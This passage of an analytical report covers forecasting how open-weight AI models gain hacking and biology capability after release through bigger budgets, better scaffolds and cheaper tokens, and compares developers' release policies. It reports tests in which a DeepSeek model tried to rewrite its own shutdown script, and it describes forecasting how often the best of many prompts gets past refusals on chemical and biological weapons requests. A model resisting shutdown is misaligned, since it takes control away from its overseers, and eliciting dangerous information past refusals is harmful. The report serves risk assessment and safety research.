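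A trial of a stronger closed model could give some advance warning, because open-weight models tend to reach a similar level later. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its closed model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the company's judgment, not an effect measured in a laboratory, but it concerns users who are more capable than the novices and a model much more capable than the one they had.

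### Partial checks by software and automated laboratories

Specialized biological models can predict some properties of a molecule or DNA sequence, which lets researchers discard poor candidates before testing them. Suppose 1% of designs work, and a filter keeps 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 8% of the remaining designs then work, so a 95% chance of finding at least one that works takes about 35 laboratory tests instead of about 300. The filter helps only with properties it can predict, and it cannot check whether someone does the experiment correctly.

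Automated laboratories could make the remaining tests faster and more consistent. There is already evidence that a model can improve a procedure when it receives clear laboratory measurements. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes CRISPR-GPT, a multi-agent system that helped junior researchers plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Both setups provided better feedback or more guidance than Active Site's participants had, though neither result shows what a novice could do alone. A developer that relies on Active Site's 2025 trial would need to consider whether outsiders will have similar help during the years its weights are in use.

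## Methods for forecasting later gains

A developer can measure many later gains before release by running its model many times, with a large budget and in several existing scaffolds. It has to forecast the gains from budgets too large to test and from the scaffolds, prices and helper models of later years. Statistical methods work best for larger budgets, because they only have to extend results the developer already has. For later tools, forecasters rely on trends, past cases and judgement.

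### From a few attempts to many

Suppose a developer can afford 80 attempts per task and wants to know what share of tasks outsiders would solve with 1,000. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, offer a method for this. Its inputs are the number of attempts b and successes s on each task. It assumes that success rates across tasks follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, so the probability of the result on one task is

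choose(b, s) · Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and picks the α and β that make the product largest. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which simplifies to

pass@k = 1 − Be(α, β + k) / Be(α, β)

With α = 0.3 and β = 3, this gives 9% for one attempt, 37% for ten and 92% for 10,000. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, it gives 9%, 33% and 83%. The two fits are less than five points apart at ten attempts, but the second leaves about twice as many tasks unsolved at 10,000.

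Results on the hardest tasks determine which fit is right, so Kazdan and colleagues make each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, they choose the one with the fewest attempts.

Earlier forecasters usually fitted a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales and extended it. The points on such a line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the slope can change beyond the tested range. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1. This share falls from 90% after one attempt to 16% after ten. A straight line through those two points predicts that 0.5% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%.

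Kazdan and colleagues back-tested their method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems in programming, mathematics and getting past a model's refusals. They hid most of the attempts and used the rest to forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth that of older methods. The straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted tasks into bins by success rate, consistently predicted too little success at large k.

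In a simulation with 64 tasks and only 256 attempts in total, the new method's typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binned method. This test favours the new method because the simulated success rates came from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution. Real benchmarks may include impossible tasks, which a beta distribution can't represent. If half the tasks have a 30% success rate and the other half are impossible, the true curve levels off at 50%, while the fitted curve keeps rising towards 100%. Kazdan and colleagues found that concentrating attempts on the unsolved tasks greatly reduced this error.

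The method requires a fixed success rate for each task, which excludes agents that learn from failed attempts. The data also don't allow tests of success rates below one in 10,000. A developer can use the method to forecast gains from repeated attempts with today's scaffold, but not gains from a better scaffold.

### From a few prompts to the best of many

Outsiders will also try far more prompts than a developer can. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the input is the probability that each tested prompt produces a given behavior, and the forecast is the probability for the best prompt among a much larger number. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for large n the best of n prompts succeeds with a probability p_n that follows

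−log p_n = C · n^(−c)

On suitable logarithmic scales, the success rate of the best prompt rises in a straight line with the number of prompts tried. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten most successful prompts. If the best of 100 prompts works 1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 5% of the time, extending the line gives 14% for the best of 10,000 and 28% for the best of 100,000.

The main back-test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, put to four Claude models. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts estimated how likely the best of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to succeed. They were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger in 34%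 of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

These experiments measured how often a model gives in to a request, which matters less for open weights because outsiders can remove the refusals. A developer could apply the same formula to success rates on a hacking task under many prompts or scaffold settings, but Jones and colleagues did not test that use. They assumed that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones and that nobody adapts to the model's answers. The first assumption does not hold for an agent design invented years after the tests.

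### Extending a capability curve

To forecast the effect of a larger token budget, a developer records how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues plot the capability curve as the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. This works if every run has the same limit. If some runs stop early for unrelated reasons, counting them as failures makes the curve too low.

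Statisticians call such runs censored, because the event might have happened later. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) records each run as min(T, C), where T is the amount of work needed for success and C is the point where the run had to stop. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, at 1, 4 and 8 million, and a server shutdown ends two others at 2 million. Counting the two as failures gives a success rate of 30%. The standard correction multiplies the share still unsolved at each success, using only the runs still going:

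9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 64%

The estimated success rate is therefore 36%. Forecasting beyond the token limit also requires a formula for how the number of tokens needed to succeed varies. In the likelihood, a successful run contributes the probability of succeeding at exactly its token count, and a run censored at its limit contributes the probability of needing more tokens than that. The forecaster chooses the curve that makes the combined results most likely, and should allow for a share of tasks that the model cannot solve with any number of tokens.

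Several curves may fit the data about equally well. If a model solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million, a curve that gains 20 points with each tenfold increase predicts 60% at 100 million. A curve whose gains halve with each tenfold increase predicts 50% at 100 million and never exceeds 60%.

Whether a run counts as censored also depends on why it stopped. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) allows a run to count as censored if it reached a limit that the testers had fixed in advance. A run that ended because the software could not read the agent's output does not count, since such a failure may be evidence about the agent's chances of success. By the same reasoning, a run that testers stop because the model keeps repeating an answer should not count as censored.

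A developer can check how much a limit held agents back by repeating the affected runs without it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, did this for the 21 of its 60 runs that had hit a limit of 5 million tokens. Some agents improved substantially and others did not. In one of the other 39 runs, which ended voluntarily, the agent delivered a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. A larger budget alone would not have helped that agent, but a scaffold that checked the file might have.

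There is also evidence against extending a steep slope indefinitely. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens and scored them with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, equivalent to a 400-point Elo lead, so repeating independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but their gains per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined. If that trend continues, building on earlier work will eventually give an agent no lasting advantage over independent attempts.

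Measuring a curve precisely takes many samples, even within the tested range. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) considers a 100-question benchmark where a verifier picks the best of up to 64 answers. With a simple fixed design, a tester would need 192,000 answers to be 95% confident that all 64 points on the curve were accurate to within about 3 percentage points. A tester who picks out one point after seeing the whole curve needs a guarantee that covers every point, because the most striking one may be partly luck. Returning to the same questions takes fewer answers, because differences between questions account for about three quarters of the variation at 64 answers.

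The test must also give the agent the same feedback an outsider would have. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 without it. A curve measured with that feedback would overestimate the gains for an outsider who cannot check answers.

AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget performance from lower-budget runs, but in July 2026 it listed this as an open question. Until such methods have a good record of accurate forecasts, a developer should run at least a sample of its hardest tasks at the largest budget it can afford.

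### Forecasts with weak and strong scaffolds

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast the benchmark scores of future models at two levels of elicitation. They fitted a straight line to predict the best models' Elo ratings from their release dates, then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a benchmark score. The Elo ratings are based on users' preferences between chatbots.

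The low forecast used their own simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast also included the best public results. The scaffold made a large difference for a single model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one known to use it. Their forecasts were:

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Reaches 90%, low | Reaches 90%, high |
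|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

By these forecasts, better elicitation was equivalent to about 22 months of model progress on fixing software bugs and 6 months on solving hacking puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the hacking gap was smaller because people had put less effort into that benchmark. A developer that used the 11-point gap as its safety margin for hacking could therefore underestimate how much outsiders would gain with more effort.

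The back-test covered 38 models on six benchmarks, mostly of reasoning and knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the method to older models and used it to predict the scores of the best newer ones, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and none of the benchmarks tested agents. The researchers also thought the forecasts could be too low because they leave out the growing use of computation when models run.

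The gap between elicitation levels on the same model, such as the 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is useful for estimating headroom. The dates describe successive new models, so they can't forecast gains for one set of weights.

### Past cases and expert judgement

A reference class is a set of similar past cases that serves as a guide to a new one. Adding past gains in percentage points can produce impossible scores, so a forecaster can compare odds instead, where odds are p / (1 − p):

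later odds = measured odds × r

GPT-4o's gain on ARC-AGI from 25% to 50% gives r = 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain on the university mathematics contest gives r = 13, and Kimi K3's on PutnamBench gives r = 180. For a new model that scores 35%, these ratios predict scores of 62%, 87% and 99%.

Such a wide range is little help unless the forecaster can narrow the class of cases. For a model that will look for software flaws, the best matches would be cases with a similar verifier, token budget and quality of baseline scaffold. The multiplier r may also depend on the starting score. To back-test the method, a forecaster could hide the newest cases, predict them from the older ones and count how often the range contains the result, but the half-dozen well-documented cases are too few for a convincing test.

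Expert judgement can cover changes for which there is no past data, such as cheap automated laboratories, but it can also be badly wrong. The panel of forecasters for Active Site's trial expected AI to more than double completion of the core tasks, but people with AI finished no more often than those without it. This was only one small trial, but forecasts of this kind have rarely been checked against a measured outcome.

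Experts are most useful when they give probabilities for precise questions whose answers someone can later check. Ryan Greenblatt's 25% estimate for gpt-oss is more informative than a yes or no, but outsiders can't score it without knowing OpenAI's threshold.

### Compute-equivalent gain and the safety buffer

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements that people make to a model after its main training. They asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with C′, then

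compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

An agent scaffold built on GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 with basic prompts on a set of programming problems. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, so the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain was more than 10. Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

Davidson and colleagues used these figures to argue for a safety buffer, but did not recommend a specific size for it. If models become dangerous at the capability level that 10²⁶ training operations would produce, and later enhancements could improve them as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute, a developer would need to start protective measures at 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

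The estimates were never very precise. One estimate of about 400 came from extending a line through only two models. Another method gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausibly high. A value can also be large because extra training barely helps with the task, rather than because the enhancement is powerful. The ratio has no meaning for tasks that no unenhanced model can do, which include many agent tasks.

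The figures are also out of date, because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. New estimates are difficult to make because developers now rarely publish how much computation they used for training. Direct measurements have largely replaced such estimates. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a score at each token budget, and AISI reports time horizons at different budgets. A forecaster who wants a common unit can convert the gain from a larger budget into months of model progress.

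### A worked example

AISI's estimates for hacking tasks show how a forecast might work. A token budget 20 times as large raised the strongest models' 80% time horizon sevenfold, from about 2 to 14 hours, so a power law through the two points has the exponent

ln 7 / ln 20 = 0.65

The example asks when an attacker with fixed spending could reach a horizon of 40 hours with the same weights. It relies on these inputs:

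| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | AISI's estimate from a fitted trend |
| Horizon with 50 million tokens | 14 hours | AISI's estimate, longer than its longest task |
| Open-weight model's curve | Same as the closed models' | Assumption |
| Exponent above 50 million tokens | 0.65 | Assumption that the slope stays constant |
| Danger threshold | 40 hours | Invented for the example |
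| Spending per attempt | The price of 50 million tokens at release | Assumption |
| Price of tokens from the same weights | Falls threefold each year | Assumption |
| Scaffold | No improvement | Assumption |

The necessary budget is

50 million × (40 / 14)^(1 / 0.65) ≈ 250 million tokens

This is about five times as many tokens as the attacker can buy at release. At a threefold yearly price fall, the same money buys five times as many after ln 5.03 / ln 3 = 1.47 years, or about 18 months. The date depends heavily on the exponent:

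| Exponent | Tokens needed | Time until the same spending is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 690 million | 29 months |
| 0.5 | 410 million | 23 months |
| 0.65 | 250 million | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 190 million | 14 months |
| 1.0 | 140 million | 11 months |

The declining slopes in *When Agents Slow Down* make the lower exponents plausible at large budgets. A better scaffold could instead raise the whole curve and make the date earlier.

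The starting point matters even more than the exponent. AISI can't distinguish a 14-hour horizon from a 30-hour one with its tasks. If the true figure is 30 hours, the exponent becomes 0.90, the attacker needs only about 69 million tokens to reach 40 hours, and the wait is less than four months. AISI also found that one recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range of budgets. That model's exponent is 0.60, close to the one in the example, but it would need 2.3 billion tokens to reach 40 hours, and the wait would be three and a half years.

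The 18 months also apply only to an attacker who can't spend more. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, 50 million tokens cost about $23 and 250 million cost $115. Someone with a single target can pay the difference on the day of release. The price matters more to someone with thousands of targets who can afford only $23 for each. A forecast that gives a date without a budget would obscure this difference.

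In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, model progress would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold gain (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings). A developer that tests only with the smaller budget therefore underestimates its model by about as much as if it had tested one from 13 months earlier.

If any one model is left out, AISI's estimate of the doubling time falls between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which makes the gain equal to 12 to 14 months of progress. AISI's earlier estimate, from November 2025, was 8 months, which would make the same gain equal to 22 months of progress. Two models released after February 2026 exceeded both trends.

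If new open-weight models improved at the February pace and used a 50-million-token budget equally well, they would go from 14 to 40 hours in about 7 months. Outsiders would then have a better model long before cheaper tokens brought the old one to the threshold. That would reduce the old model's marginal risk, but its absolute risk still rises as its tokens become cheaper.

### Two ways to count too much

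A forecaster who adds up separate gains can count the same tasks twice. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. A larger budget adds 20 and a better scaffold also adds 20, but 15 of the added tasks are the same. Adding the gains predicts 80 solved tasks, but the two changes tested separately solve only 65 different tasks, including the original 40. The combination may also solve tasks that neither change solves alone, so the total could exceed 65. The only reliable way to find the combined gain is to test the better scaffold with the larger budget.

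Multiplying compute-equivalent gains has the same problem. Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements for the same task have diminishing returns, so gains of 5 and 20 would together give much less than 100. They had too few studies of combined enhancements to measure the effect.

Published price trends can also mislead a forecaster, because they include savings from switching to newer, more efficient models, which someone who keeps using the old weights doesn't get. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, but much of that drop comes from such switching. Applying the full rate to the worked example would shorten the estimated wait from 18 months to less than 8.

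*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives a clear example of such a switch. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 to reach a certain score on a set of machine learning tasks, and Llama-3.3-70B later reached the same score for about $0.0014. The price of reaching that score fell by a factor of more than 400, but this comparison doesn't show whether the price of running GPT-4 changed.

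Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* likewise reports that the price of a given capability is falling, whichever model provides it. It adds that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less.

Even the threefold rate in the example is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much different causes contribute to the falling price of a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that analysis's rates as about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and threefold for better algorithms among open-weight models. It criticizes the threefold figure for relying on few benchmarks and a small selection of open models over a short period. More importantly for headroom, the threefold figure includes gains from better models, so it is not the rate for a fixed set of weights.

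With hardware improvements alone, the attacker in the example would have to wait more than six years. Better software for running the model can shorten the wait considerably. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, a comparison of chips running open-weight models, shows that the cost of running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has fallen 40% on one type of chip and 56% on another since early October 2026, or by factors of 1.7 and 2.3. Combined with a year of hardware progress, these factors become about 2.2 and 3.0, so a threefold fall in cost in the first year is possible.

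A rapid fall in price is less likely to continue when the weights are fixed, because engineers usually make the easiest improvements first. If the price fell threefold in the first year and 1.3-fold in each later year, the attacker would reach 40 hours after about three years. An estimate for fixed weights should therefore show both a slow and a fast price decline instead of using a single market-wide rate.

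### What a usable estimate contains

Besides naming an actor, a budget and a date, a usable estimate gives a range. For the attacker in the example, 18 months after release, it might be this:

"An attacker who spends $23 per attempt on the same weights, using today's public scaffolds, will have an 80% time horizon of 16 to 52 hours."

The lower figure assumes that prices fall 1.3-fold a year and the exponent is 0.4, while the upper figure assumes a threefold yearly fall and an exponent of 0.8. The 40-hour threshold lies inside the range, so a developer that wants the whole range below its threshold can't release the model on this evidence. If the starting horizon is 30 hours instead of 14, the upper end roughly doubles.

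A developer should make separate estimates for actors with different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues note that the high end of a capability curve shows what well-resourced actors could achieve, while the low end shows what people with little money could achieve. To estimate a range for the gains from better scaffolds, the developer needs separate evidence from trials of several agents before release and from comparable past cases.

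The developer should also choose measurable events that will trigger a repeat of the estimate. One could be a public scaffold that raises the model's score on a fixed set of tasks by more than the forecast allowed, and another could be prices falling faster than the upper path assumes. SemiAnalysis' *Historical Trends* already tracks how efficiently chips run one fixed open-weight model, DeepSeek R1-0528, and a developer could do the same for its own model. The release of a stronger model that can write plans or scaffolds for the old one should also trigger a repeat.

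A developer can use a new estimate to warn defenders and change the margin for the next release, although it can't recall the weights it has already released. It should also keep its old forecasts and compare them with what outsiders achieve, since the field has few back-tests on real releases.

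## How developers' release policies treat the headroom

A forecast of later gains affects a release only if the developer's policy allows for it. Five details of a policy show whether it does: the elicitation required, the budget for that elicitation, the type of attacker assumed, the safety margin, and the events that prompt a new assessment. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy partly covers the safety margin and the events that prompt a new assessment, but published accounts of it don't mention a budget.

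### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company places each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking does not affect its tiers. A model could be in the lowest tier for chemical and biological weapons and the highest for cyberattacks. Presumably the highest tier governs the release, because DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without the hacking ability in them.

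The tiers depend on two reference points, the strongest model that anyone can download and the leading closed models. The most detailed account of the conditions comes from the technology reporter 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*:

| Tier | Capability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
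| L2 | At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an internal committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome the company treats as unacceptable. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), published by the news site 观察者网, DeepSeek took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it can do. The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts.

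DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately. Before publishing any model's weights, it tests the model without the hosted service's filters, since people who download the weights won't have those filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in Concordia AI's recent tests, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. Those tests measured the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, but a capability score from the hosted service could likewise understate what the downloaded model can do.

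The policy's status is uncertain. 观察者网 found on December 4 that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and worked from copies that readers had saved. The outlet gave no reason for the removal.

### A margin without a stated size

程 goes through the document part by part and mentions no token budget, number of attempts or choice of scaffold. Turning off the filters stops them from lowering the score, but it doesn't add any search. DeepSeek could meet the requirement as reported with one attempt per task and a small token budget.

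The safety margin is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek must record it internally before publishing the weights of an L3 model, and 程 lists how to quantify it among the policy's real tests. A margin in percentage points means little without the budget used to get the score. Suppose the red line corresponds to 60% on a hacking test and a model scores 45% with 2.5 million tokens, leaving a margin of 15 points. If the model gains 12 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, it reaches the red line at about 44 million tokens, which would cost an attacker around $20 per attempt at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

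DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, summarizing the test results and the reasons for the decision. If the card leaves out the margin and the test budget, outsiders will be in the position METR was in with gpt-oss, when OpenAI had thresholds but didn't share them.

Under the policy, DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood, and uncertainty (with its sources) for each hazard, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. A forecast of headroom, given as a range for later gains, would fit under uncertainty, but nothing in the published accounts indicates that DeepSeek plans to include one.

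DeepSeek runs new assessments during training, at deployment and at major version updates. It also follows public reports and research about its released models. The company would probably notice if somebody published a scaffold that doubled an old model's hacking score, but that isn't one of the listed occasions for a new assessment.

According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability when it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. Alibaba and Tencent have also announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. Search makes it harder to tell whether removing a capability has worked. If training cuts a model's success rate on a task from 20% to 2%, a test that allows one attempt shows a 90% reduction, but someone who can try the task eleven times still has about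 a 20% chance of succeeding.

When a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so a user can't reactivate it. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defenses available for open weights, but they add that a user can still supply the missing information when running the model, through document retrieval or other tools. A developer that relies on filtering would therefore need to test the model with a scaffold that supplies this information.

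### One model in three tiers

DeepSeek compares its models with others instead of measuring them against a fixed score. This has an advantage for headroom: if a new scaffold improves every model equally, the ranking doesn't change. But capability curves can cross. Suppose a new model scores lower than both reference models with 2.5 million tokens but makes better use of a large budget. It gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens, while the strongest open-weight model gains 5 and the closed one 5.5. (All the numbers are invented.)

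| Tokens per task | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 35% | 40% | 50% | L1 |
| 100 million | 54% | 48% | 59% | L2 |
| 1 billion | 66% | 53% | 64% | L3 |

The same weights qualify for routine release or need a documented margin, depending only on how long the testers let the model run.

Repeated attempts can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose the reference model always solves the same 40 of 100 tasks and never solves the others, while a new model has a 40% chance of solving each of 80 tasks and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per task, the new model solves 32 on average and ranks below the reference model. With ten attempts per task, it solves about 80, twice as many as the reference model.

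Some evidence suggests that a small test budget tends to place a release candidate too low relative to the open-weight model it has to be compared with. The candidate is normally the newer of the two, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' scores tended to climb faster with budget on hacking tasks. Comparisons with closed models may have the opposite error. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but fell behind on a long simulated attack, so an open-weight model that looks level with the best closed models at a small budget may be below them at a large one.

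Mismatched tests could distort a developer's comparison more than crossing curves. A developer might compare a quick test of its own model with its rivals' best published scores, which outsiders obtained with large budgets and well-tuned scaffolds. In AISI's hacking data, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens improved results as much as 12 to 14 months of model progress. On short tasks, the leading open-weight models in AISI's July comparison matched closed models only four or five months older. The effect of a budget mismatch could therefore exceed the whole gap between L1 and L3.

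DeepSeek could deal with most of this by running its candidate and the reference models in the same scaffolds at several budgets. It would then assign the highest tier that the candidate reaches at any budget a relevant attacker could afford. It would need to pay for access to closed models and get around their refusals, so its results for the frontier reference will remain less certain than those for the open one.

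### Lower thresholds and three zones

Concordia AI and Z.AI published their framework for open-weight models in November 2026, a few weeks before DeepSeek's policy appeared. It is guidance for any developer, and Tse and colleagues start from an absolute question: how much harm a release could do in the society that receives it. They consider four dimensions together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people run the model
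- the threat source, which includes the four tiers of actor from ordinary users to well-resourced groups
- the enabling capability, or what the model makes possible without further safeguards
- societal resilience, or how well people can withstand and recover from the harm

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The developer judges all four together, with no separate test for each. The same weights can therefore be acceptable one year and unacceptable later, or the reverse if defenses improve.

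The framework also sets a stricter standard for open weights than for hosted models. A hosted model's filters and monitoring reduce some of the risk, so an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability. This works as a safety margin, though Tse and colleagues don't give it a size. A developer that lowers its threshold from 60% to 50% has allowed for ten percentage points of headroom, but gains in earlier experiments ranged from smaller than that to much larger.

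The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that outsiders have altered, and the developer can publish the weights in full. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until a new assessment. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others protect themselves.

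Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the worst case by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights and altering its internal activations. They argue that these attacks give tighter upper bounds on what outsiders could extract than ordinary tests do. Their claim is too optimistic for hacking, because fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's score, while OpenAI projected a much larger gain from repeated attempts.

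The framework is stronger on reassessment. Under it, developers should retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or release method. Of these, agent abilities are closest to headroom. The rule would cover a developer that releases a new coding agent with old weights, and a small extension would cover an outsider's scaffold that has the same effect. Tse and colleagues also want estimates for open-weight models reported with their uncertainty, because it is wider than for hosted models.

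### Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Meta and Google

Thinking Machines has a general approach to release but no standard yet. At each step, the company chooses the most open form of access the evidence supports and uses what it learns for the next step. It acknowledges that it has not decided which evidence should justify wider access, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what should stop the process. It plans to publish criteria.

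The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, came closer to requiring search. It called for testing with the best scaffolds available at the time, the model's highest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses, plus fine-tuning if OpenAI planned to publish the weights. It treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. In practice, the framework left OpenAI a lot of discretion, as the company's brief work on scaffolds for gpt-oss shows.

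Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, told testers to prepare a model with the tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker might use, and allowed them to consider what an attack would cost. It referred to tools in the current ecosystem, so the test doesn't account for tools developed after release. The framework reserved its most serious level for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so its definition of danger includes marginal risk.

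In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective training compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, with warning levels set low enough to leave a buffer for gains between tests. This works well for growth in the company's own models. But an outsider's new scaffold for one of Google's open-weight Gemma models would not trigger a test, because it changes neither training compute nor fine-tuning progress.

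The four policies with the most to offer on these points compare as follows:

| Policy | Elicitation | Token budget | Attacker | Margin | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | No service filters | None reported | Threat sources in the red-line analysis | Documented for L3; size not reported | Training, deployment, major updates |
| Tse and colleagues | Fine-tuning and other changes to the weights | None in the risk analysis | Up to a well-resourced group | Lower threshold than for hosted models; no number | Changes in training, tools, agents or release mode |
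| Thinking Machines | Fine-tuning to remove refusals | None reported | Not specified | Not yet defined | Each step toward wider access |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Best current scaffolds, no refusals, fine-tuning for open weights | None | The attacker in each threat model | Score treated as a lower bound; no number | New elicitation methods |

If a release policy doesn't specify a token budget, two developers could follow it exactly and get very different scores for the same model. A developer could add one with existing methods by stating the largest budget it tested and whether the score was still rising at that budget.

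### Whether one more model matters

DeepSeek's L1 tier and the decision to release Inkling both rely on an argument about marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding the new weights would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model without protecting anyone.

Thinking Machines used this argument with a sensible qualification. It called the finding that Inkling did not extend the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", so it also asked whether the model's image and audio abilities, accessibility or ease of customization could make harmful capability easier to use. That assessment should also include the cost of each attempt.

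Defenders can use the same search. Fort's experiments with small models suggest that a company can scan its own source code as often as it likes and repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a defender and an attacker each use a scanner that finds 90 of them. If the scanners' misses are unrelated, the attacker finds only about nine flaws that the defender missed. If both use the same model, they will probably miss many of the same flaws, so the attacker will find even fewer that the defender missed.

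This benefit depends on the repairs reaching users. The attacker in the example can still use all 90 flaws against anyone who has not installed the repairs. Thinking Machines warns of such attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems, and Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defenses spread faster than the open models improve. The defensive case is also weaker in biology, because a software update cannot fix a vulnerability in the human body.

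The usual reply is that small increases in risk add up. Tse and colleagues agree and advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase should change the threshold for release. Headroom makes the problem worse. Suppose the danger threshold is 60% and two developers each have a model that scores 45%. Each expects the other to publish, concludes that its own release will add no risk, and publishes too. A year later, better scaffolds raise both models to 65%. Each developer was right that its own decision made no difference, but if neither had published, nobody could have downloaded a model above the danger threshold.

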